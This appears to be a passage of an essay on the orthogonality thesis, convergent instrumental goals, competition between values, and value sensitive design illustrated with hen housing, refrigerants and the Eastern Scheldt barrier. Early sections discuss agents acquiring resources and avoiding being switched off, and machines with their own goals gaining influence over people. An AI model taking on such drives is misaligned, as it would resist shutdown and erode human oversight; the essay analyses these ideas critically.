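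Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes two forms of the claim. The weak form is that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong form adds that making such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. The article supports the thesis with a thought experiment in which aliens pay us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many paperclips, and an agent that wanted them for their own sake could use the same reasoning.

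The example shows that an agent can plan for a goal even if the goal is not worth having, but not that such agents are likely to arise. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often defend the modest claim that intelligence and strange goals could go together, then write as if they had shown that we should expect almost no relation between the two.

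Bostrom also argued, as the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had in 2008, that most final goals give an agent some of the same instrumental goals. An agent that wants to protect a forest and one that wants to make paperclips both need energy and materials, and both will achieve less if they waste them or are switched off too soon. So both have a reason to acquire resources, use them efficiently and avoid being switched off. There are exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to own nothing.

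This keeps efficiency instrumental, because each agent measures efficiency by its own output. The forest's protector has no reason to admire a process that turns trees into paperclips with little waste, or to acquire more once the forest is as safe as it can be.

An agent that values resources only as a means might behave exactly like one that values them for their own sake, so an observer who sees an agent accumulating wealth cannot tell whether accumulation has become its final goal. We could tell for certain by giving the agent one last day on which to act. The first kind of agent would spend all its resources on its goal, while the second would keep them.

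### Land, Taylor and the debate of 2026

The British philosopher Nick Land holds that these drives (self-preservation, acquiring resources, efficiency and greater intelligence) are the only ultimate ends, rather than means to other ends. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted on LessWrong in 2026, restates his argument as the claim that "nature has not produced final values except by exaggerating instrumental ones". For example, animals that enjoyed sweet food got more energy, and people now enjoy sweetness for its own sake.

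But if natural selection turned many different means into ends, the result is a wide variety of ends, not a single value. People came to love music, their friends and their children, and many would give up money or even their lives for their children. Land needs a further argument that the drive for intelligence and resources will eventually displace these other ends.

Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis (2024) falls between the views of Land and Bostrom. She rejects both the view that goals converge as intelligence grows and the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. She thinks agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that change with learning and goals that stay the same.

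One of her reasons is that an agent has to state its goals in terms of what it thinks exists. Suppose a woman wants above all to please the spirits of a wood, and then learns that there are no spirits. She cannot keep her goal as it was, so she may decide to protect the trees, to honour the ancestors who believed in the spirits, or to give the goal up. What she has learned does not determine which she should choose. Her goal has changed, but learning has not brought it closer to any goal that all intelligent agents share.

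The example counts against the idea that goals and abilities are always separable in design. It is not evidence that goals drift towards efficiency, since none of the woman's three choices is more efficient than the others until she has a goal to measure them by. Someone could also say that her real goal was always to show respect for the wood, and that only her beliefs have changed. In many cases we may have no way to tell whether a person's goal has changed or only their beliefs.

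*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* goes further than Taylor. It argues that long competition is unlikely to produce a brilliant paperclip-maker, though it accepts that one is possible and that intelligence doesn't make anyone kind. Such an agent would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that cared directly about becoming more capable. All this would take effort that its rivals didn't have to spend.

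The essay doesn't estimate how much this work would slow the paperclip-maker's growth, and the amount matters. If growth fell from 5 per cent to 4.99 per cent, the paperclip-maker would still hold almost 49 per cent of the total after 500 years, and would take about 50,000 years to fall below 1 per cent. If it had to work out what a paperclip was just once, the slowdown would not compound.

Defenders of orthogonality can also reply that the thesis concerns which agents are possible, as Arbital's weak form states, and that everyone expects competition to favour some goals over others. This is correct but does not answer the claim about competition. A commenter on the essay objects more directly that ants are enormously successful without being clever, and that a world in which simple agents could copy themselves using almost no resources might favour huge numbers of them over a few very intelligent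 ones. The reply is that ants are not competing with people for control of the world, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than the ants could adapt. That may be true of ants, but competition will favour more thinking only where its benefits outweigh the time and energy it takes.

The essay's hardest case is an agent that defeats all its rivals before competition can change it. The essay argues that this agent would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for unknown threats. These are reasons for the agent to stay intelligent, but they do not show that it would come to value intelligence for its own sake, because an agent that wants paperclips has the same reasons to guard against threats as one that wants to be more intelligent.

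Competition can also favour values other than efficiency or intelligence. A comment on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, a related LessWrong post, gives the example of agents who face the same prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. When they expect to meet repeatedly, each can gain by cooperating, so competition may favour agents that value cooperation. Which values selection favours therefore depends on the environment, which people can sometimes change.

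### Saving now and spending later

The AI researcher Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" is roughly that whatever one group can do to gain lasting influence, another group of similar size can copy. If so, a group could compete without giving up its values. The second group in the table could reinvest its income just as the first does, and spend the proceeds on music later. Acting on its values would then not have to slow its growth every year.

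In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion, Christiano considers a case in which people save less than machines do. Machines with goals of their own control 1 per cent of the world, and people control the other 99 per cent. If the machines devote everything they control to long-term influence and people devote only a tenth, the machines might end up with about 10 per cent of the influence. He regards this as a one-time gain rather than one that keeps growing.

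Suppose, for example, that the second group in the table puts a tenth of its wealth into a fund that grows at 5 per cent, while the rest still grows at 4 per cent. The fund will always be a tenth as large as the first group's wealth, so after 500 years the second group holds about 10 per cent of the total, instead of under 1 per cent.

But the fund keeps pace only if nobody spends it. If competition never ends, a group will lose ground whenever it starts spending. If it reinvested everything for 100 years and then spent enough that its growth slowed to 4 per cent, its share would fall from a half to 28 per cent over the following century. Postponing spending works best if growth eventually stops, for example because all the land and energy are securely owned.

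Some values also have to be acted on now. A city that saves its bus money for a century does not help the patients who need the clinic today. And the trustees might come to want the fund's growth for its own sake. The group would then lose the value it was saving for, even though it still had its wealth.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries more broadly that good values may lose to "locust-like" ones that seek growth and power for their own sake. He thinks this could happen even if people knew how to make machines that did what they wanted. The strategy-stealing assumption fails for people who care about preventing suffering, because they cannot freely copy a strategy that causes a great deal of it. Their values limit how they gain power as well as what they do with it.

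### Slack

A group has slack if it has more resources than it needs to survive. The argument from slack denies that a group loses the ability to act on its value when it loses its share. Alchian's own argument allows for slack, because a firm needs some profit to survive but not the maximum. A family bakery can close on Sundays for a century if its customers are loyal and its rent stays low. Similarly, the second group in the table has the resources for far more music after 100 years than at the start.

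Kulveit and colleagues accept that a culture can flourish while its influence declines. They compare the possible future of human culture with the present position of Indigenous cultures in North America. Many Indigenous artists there have better tools and wider audiences than before, but their cultures remain marginal within the states where they live. Slack may let people keep their songs and ceremonies while leaving them little say over laws, land or trade.

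Slack also depends on what rivals can take. If the bakery's landlord can let the shop to a chain for twice the rent, the bakers may have to open on Sundays or leave. So slack protects values that need little land or energy, such as music, better than values that need a lot, such as keeping a large forest wild. It gives almost no protection against a rival willing to use force.

### Agreed limits on competition

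People can also dispute the assumption that nobody restrains the faster group. If both groups agreed to spend the same share of income on music, both would grow at 4 per cent, and each would keep half the total. England's limits on factory hours also covered competing mills, so an owner who obeyed them did not lose business to an English competitor who worked children longer, though he might still lose it to a foreign one.

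A tax could have the same effect without requiring the first group to care about music. A yearly tax of just under 1 per cent of the first group's wealth would reduce its growth to 4 per cent. If the money went to the second group, about half that rate would keep the two groups equal. Christiano mentions taxing savers as a way for a majority to win back influence.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is fairly optimistic about agreements on AI because only a few states and companies lead the field, they deal with one another repeatedly, and they could use truthful AI to predict the effects of competing and to help them negotiate. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful because companies have an incentive to resist regulation and states to outdo one another. The small number of parties should help, but only if each can check what the others are doing, since a single state that secretly kept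 growing at 5 per cent would gain on all the rest.

Agreed limits change more than the other replies to the competition argument do, because they alter what competition rewards instead of leaving each group to cope with it. If somebody can enforce them, they make growth separable in design from the value it is meant to serve. Delay makes such limits harder to secure. The two groups start equally strong and can bargain on equal terms, but after 200 years the second would be asking a group with 87 per cent of the wealth to accept a tax.

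## Designing technologies to serve chosen values

Limits on competition would give people more freedom to build what they want, but people would still have to work out how to build it. Since the 1980s, Batya Friedman and other human-computer interaction researchers have developed ways to consider moral values throughout the design of a technology. They want the technology's built-in values to match the values it is supposed to serve, so their work mainly concerns separation in design.

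### Value sensitive design

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning set out a method that combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Public Sphere Project's *Value Sensitive Design* explains each one. In a conceptual investigation, designers ask whom a technology affects, which values it supports or weakens, and how to choose between competing values. In an empirical one, they study the people affected and the relevant laws. In a technical one, they examine how well existing mechanisms support a value, or develop new ones to support it better.

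Suppose a bus agency wants to replace cash fares with a phone app. Its designers might first identify privacy and access as the values at stake, then learn from interviews that some clinic patients have no phone. They could check whether a prepaid card would work for these patients and whether the app or the card has to store people's journeys. If the card stores them, the designers have to think about privacy again, so they will probably go through the investigations more than once.

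The method also covers indirect stakeholders, people whom a technology affects although they never use it. In one of Friedman and colleagues' case studies, large screens in an office showed the public space outside, as a window would. The screens might improve the office workers' well-being, but they also raised a question about the privacy of people in that space.

### From a value to a measurement

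Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, says that designers have to decide what a value means and then translate it into requirements. If privacy means secrecy, for example, a health app should collect as little data as possible. If it means control, the app should let users decide who sees their data. If it means keeping information in its proper context, the app should let a patient's doctor see her records but not her employer.

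Van de Poel uses a values hierarchy to translate values at the top into more specific norms, and those norms into design requirements at the bottom. Delft Design for Values (2018) gives his example of hen housing.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | Animal welfare |
| Norms | Each hen should have enough living space, and there should be laying nests |
| Requirements for living space | At least 450 cm² of floor per hen, and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area |

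Designers can also work from requirements back to values by asking what each requirement is for. A required floor area, for example, is meant to provide living space, which is meant to support welfare.

The levels of a value hierarchy do not follow logically from one another. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* makes this point with a hierarchy that begins with autonomy and ends with requirements such as always showing users their options. Someone could accept the value of autonomy and still object that a list of a hundred options would confuse people. Similarly, the phrase "enough living space" does not imply a figure of 450 cm², which is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. Whoever settles on that figure has probably considered the price of eggs as well as the needs of the hen. Once the figure is in a regulation, it can become part of what Feenberg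 calls a technical code and look like a purely technical matter.

Delft Design for Values raises the possibility that another idea of animal welfare would have led to different norms. Some scientists who study animal behaviour understand welfare as meeting the needs animals have in nature. On that view, a hen should have a nest if hens need one in nature. If welfare depends instead on how the hen feels, designers might measure her stress and would include a nest only if she felt worse without it.

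### Weighing, thresholds and new specifications

Designers usually have to serve several values, which can conflict. *Informatiedocument leefoppervlaktes* (Ellen and de Buisonjé, 2015) reports that giving farm animals more floor space generally increases ammonia emissions, so improving the animals' welfare may harm the environment.

One response is to put all the values on a common scale, such as money, and choose the design with the highest total, but this requires putting a price on a hen's comfort. If designers know only how the options rank on each value, they may have no way to combine the rankings. Suppose that three hen houses rank A, B, C on welfare, B, C, A on clean air and C, A, B on cost. A beats B on two of the three values, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no hen house beats both of the others. A theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow also applies here.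 It shows that with at least two values and three options, no general rule can turn such rankings into an overall ranking without breaking at least one of a few reasonable conditions, such as that no single value always determines the result.

Another response is to set a threshold for each value and accept any design that meets them all. This requires no common scale and can rule out morally unacceptable designs. But thresholds, like other constraints, may secure only the minimum. They can also exclude a good design for a tiny shortfall. If the minimum were 450 cm² per hen, a house with 449 cm² would fail even if it halved the ammonia.

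Van de Poel also suggests looking for another adequate specification of the same value. Refrigerator makers did this in the 1990s, when a ban on CFCs forced them to find new coolants. Industry at first took safety to mean that the coolant must not burn, and preferred HFC-134a, which contributes much more to global warming than the flammable alternatives. Greenpeace persuaded a manufacturer in the former East Germany to use a flammable coolant, and a German institute certified the refrigerator as safe. Safety now meant that the whole refrigerator had a low risk of explosion, which engineers could achieve with a coolant that burns. The manufacturer could reduce the harm to the climate without giving up safety, because the conflict had depended on how people specified safety.

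### The Eastern Scheldt barrier

Engineers can also ease a conflict by inventing a new option. In 1953, a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. The government then planned to close off the Eastern Scheldt, an estuary in the south-west, which was the safest option but the worst for wildlife. By the end of the 1960s, environmentalists were objecting that the estuary would lose its tides and salt water, and fishermen feared for their livelihoods. They proposed raising the surrounding dikes instead, which was the best option for wildlife but probably the least safe.

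In June 1972, students from Delft and Wageningen published a plan for a barrier that would normally let the tide through but that operators could close when a storm threatened. The government completed a barrier of this kind in 1986. *Values in water* (Doorn, 2018) quotes Queen Beatrix's announcement at the completion ceremony that "Zeeland is safe", referring to the province around the estuary.

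The barrier shows that two values can conflict in every available design even if they don't conflict in principle. It was still a compromise, since a permanent dam would have been safer. *Zo kan het ook*, a Dutch book, describes how the barrier settled a long political conflict and considers its future as the climate changes. If the sea rises and operators keep closing the barrier at the same water level, they will have to close it more often, and the conflict between safety and tides may return.

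Value sensitive design includes a way to look for such solutions. Designers list features that some stakeholders strongly oppose, called value dams, and features that most stakeholders want, called value flows. In these terms, permanently closing the estuary was a value dam, and so was leaving it without a barrier, which the government's water agency opposed. A barrier that could open and close was a value flow. But the students devised their plan before value sensitive design existed, so although the case is evidence that redesign can ease a conflict, it isn't evidence that this method is good at finding the redesign.

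Dutch researchers have tried to do the same for hens. Groot Koerkamp and Bos (2008) looked for new kinds of housing because they did not expect existing cage-free systems to be viable on the larger farms that still kept about 40 per cent of the country's laying hens in battery cages. In a related project on chickens raised for meat, Hoeks, Bokkers and colleagues (2011), in *Brief of Requirements of the Broiler*, say that welfare seems to conflict with economic and ecological requirements when people adapt current systems, but that designers can resolve the conflict by starting from scratch. Their institute produced the redesigns, so the claim needs independent evidence from working farms.

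### Whose values count

Stakeholders in a design may hold values that designers should not build into a technology. Van de Poel's example is people who think it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender. He concludes that designers should not accept stakeholders' values uncritically, but that designers and their clients should not decide alone which values are moral. He recommends that people deliberate about this together.

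Some critics say that design for values has no moral basis, while others say it relies too much on supposedly universal values. Van de Poel replies that people disagree about morality, so the method should not be tied to one moral theory. This is a good reason for leaving the choice of theory open, but somebody still has to decide which of the stakeholders' values to reject, and the method has no rule for who makes the final decision.

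Stakeholders sometimes agree on a requirement without agreeing on the reason for it. An animal welfare campaigner may want nests for the hens' sake, while a farmer may want them because they make eggs easier to collect. But when stakeholders bargain, the strongest may get their way and harm people who are absent, such as future generations. Hens can't bargain either, so they depend on others to represent their interests.

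### Whether the values survive in use

A value can also be lost when designers translate it into requirements. A bare wire cage can have 450 cm² of floor per hen and the required height, and an inspector who checked only those two figures would have to approve it. Working back up the hierarchy helps because a designer who remembers that the floor area is meant to serve welfare can ask whether the hens are doing well, whereas a builder who receives only the list of requirements may never ask.

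Even an adequate design does not determine how people will use it. Van de Poel accepts this objection but replies that a design still determines which actions are open to users. He also gives the example of an appliance that needs less energy and is therefore cheaper to run, so people may use it more and cancel out the saving.

There is little evidence that these methods work. In 2024, van de Poel knew of few good examples of projects that addressed several values from start to finish and were then systematically evaluated. He adds that there is no good method yet for checking whether a design embodies the intended values. He therefore prefers the phrase "design for privacy" to "privacy by design", which seems to imply that the design will succeed.

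Hens should be one of the easier cases to evaluate, because trained assessors can examine the birds themselves and have done so in several kinds of housing. Groot Koerkamp and Bos report that more Dutch hens moved into animal-friendlier housing between 2003 and 2005, but this doesn't measure the hens' welfare. Eurogroup for Animals' *Optimising Laying Hens Welfare* (2021) points out that the design and management of cage-free housing also have an important effect on welfare. Assessing the birds can show which housing is better for them. To find out whether design for values helps, researchers would also have to compare housing designed with the method to housing designed without it.

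### Values that change after the design is fixed

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what effects it will have. By the time they know the effects, the technology has become so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive.

The values themselves may change too. *Value Change and Technological Design* (van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several ways this can happen. A new value may emerge, as sustainability did in the design of energy technologies. An existing value may turn out to be relevant, as health did when people living near wind turbines complained of the noise. Priorities may shift, as when carmakers began to pay more attention to the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. People may also come to understand a value differently,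 or translate it into new requirements.

Hen housing shows how expensive such changes can be. The European Union banned traditional battery cages from 1 January 2012, according to a report on making the poultry sector sustainable by the Dutch university Wageningen UR. The law still allowed "enriched" cages, and farmers in some countries invested heavily in them. But by 2021, according to Eurogroup for Animals, major retailers had promised to stop buying eggs from any caged hens by 2025 or earlier, and some countries had introduced or announced their own bans. A farmer who had bought enriched cages to comply with the law might have to replace them long before they wore out.

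Van der Weij and colleagues propose that designers anticipate changes in values, for instance by writing scenarios of the moral disputes a technology may cause. They also suggest trying out technologies on a small scale and monitoring their effects for as long as people use them. 4TU.Ethics' *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* (2023) gives the example of ride-sharing apps, whose contribution to violence against women became clear only once people were using them. Companies later added an emergency button and screened drivers better. A pilot might have revealed the danger earlier, although a small one could easily miss a rare crime.

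The Delft group's other proposals are to design technologies that are adaptable or flexible in use. People can later alter an adaptable technology, such as a building made of modules. A technology that is flexible in use can serve different values without being altered, like a thermostat that people can set by hand. Both make it easier to separate a technology's purpose from values that people no longer want it to promote. However, designs that allow more uses, such as a thermostat that a household can turn up as well as down, do less to hold people to the value the designers chose.

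The remaining strategy is value robustness, choosing a design that will still be good enough if people's priorities change. To achieve this, van der Weij and colleagues recommend the design with the best average score across several sets of values. But having the best average is different from being good enough under each set, as scores out of ten for three imaginary hen houses show.

| | If cheap eggs matter most | If clean air matters most | If welfare matters most | Average |
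|---|---|---|---|---|
| House A | 9 | 3 | 3 | 5.0 |
| House B | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.3 |
| House C | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.7 |

House C has the best average, but it would be useless if welfare became the priority. If a score of 5 is good enough, only House B is robust. Someone who wants robustness should therefore look at the lowest score as well as the average, though no calculation can include a value nobody has thought of yet.

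### Whether designers can correct artefacts alone

A designer who wants to give hens more room has to find a farmer who will pay for it, and the farmer may have to sell to supermarkets that buy the cheapest eggs. Some writers conclude that people cannot correct artefacts without also changing the institutions that set their goals. The successful redesigns partly support this, since the new refrigerator needed a certificate and the storm barrier needed a government willing to abandon its original plan.

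The Consilience Project, a publisher of essays on society and technology, proposes "axiological design", named after axiology, the study of value. Designers would treat a technology's effects on people's minds and relationships as central to their work, and ethics would come before engineering. They would also assess technologies that develop together as a set, such as smartphones with their apps, networks and data centres, instead of judging each one separately.

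In practice, this would mainly lead designers to consider a wider range of effects. A bus agency planning a ticket app would ask what happens to people without smartphones when shops, banks and clinics are also moving to apps. It might then keep accepting cash, even if its app caused few problems by itself.

The proposal has two difficulties. First, the Consilience Project says that many of technology's effects on values are unpredictable, and designers cannot plan for effects they cannot foresee. Axiological design would therefore still need the monitoring that the Delft group recommends. Second, the essay says that today's technologies grew out of many local decisions, mostly driven by markets, and that people who refuse a new technology often lose out to those who adopt it. If so, no designer controls all of these technologies, and a conscientious company could lose business to a careless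 one. The essay mentions regulation but expects a good future to depend primarily on design, and its own account of competition is a reason to doubt that. It acknowledges that people are still exploring how the approach might work at scale.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want to change institutions and AI systems together. They describe how a value can get distorted as it passes through an institution. For example, a person joins a social network for meaningful connection, but the company counts daily users, its advertisers count ad views, and its investors look at quarterly revenue. An engineer who redesigned the site to help people spend more time with friends and less time on screens might serve the original value well and still be overruled.

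Edelman and colleagues would start by changing how institutions represent what people care about. Records of people's choices mix values with habit, addiction and social pressure, while written principles such as "be helpful" leave too much open to interpretation. The researchers propose "thick models of value", which would also represent why something matters to people and how it relates to their other values. Some of these models exclude things people want only as a means to something else. A bus agency using such a model would record access to friends or treatment as a value, but not passengers per dollar.

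Researchers have tried one method of this kind on a narrow question about AI, namely how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviewed Americans about the question. Some participants first gave answers such as telling her to follow the Bible, but on reflection they cared about things like whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which values would make someone wiser in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph". In a representative sample, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. That figure measures whether people accepted the procedure, not whether the resulting advice would help anyone.

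The proposal that would change most in practice is for an intermediary to negotiate on behalf of many customers and pay companies according to how much they improve those customers' lives, judged by the customers' own values. This would give the social network a reason to accept the engineer's redesign. But the intermediary would need some measure of people's lives, and companies would have an incentive to improve the measure instead, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among their open questions, and say that work on thick models is still mostly theoretical. A city could test a modest version by paying its bus operator partly for the number of patients who reach the clinic, then comparing patients' access to care with that in a similar city that pays only by the passenger.
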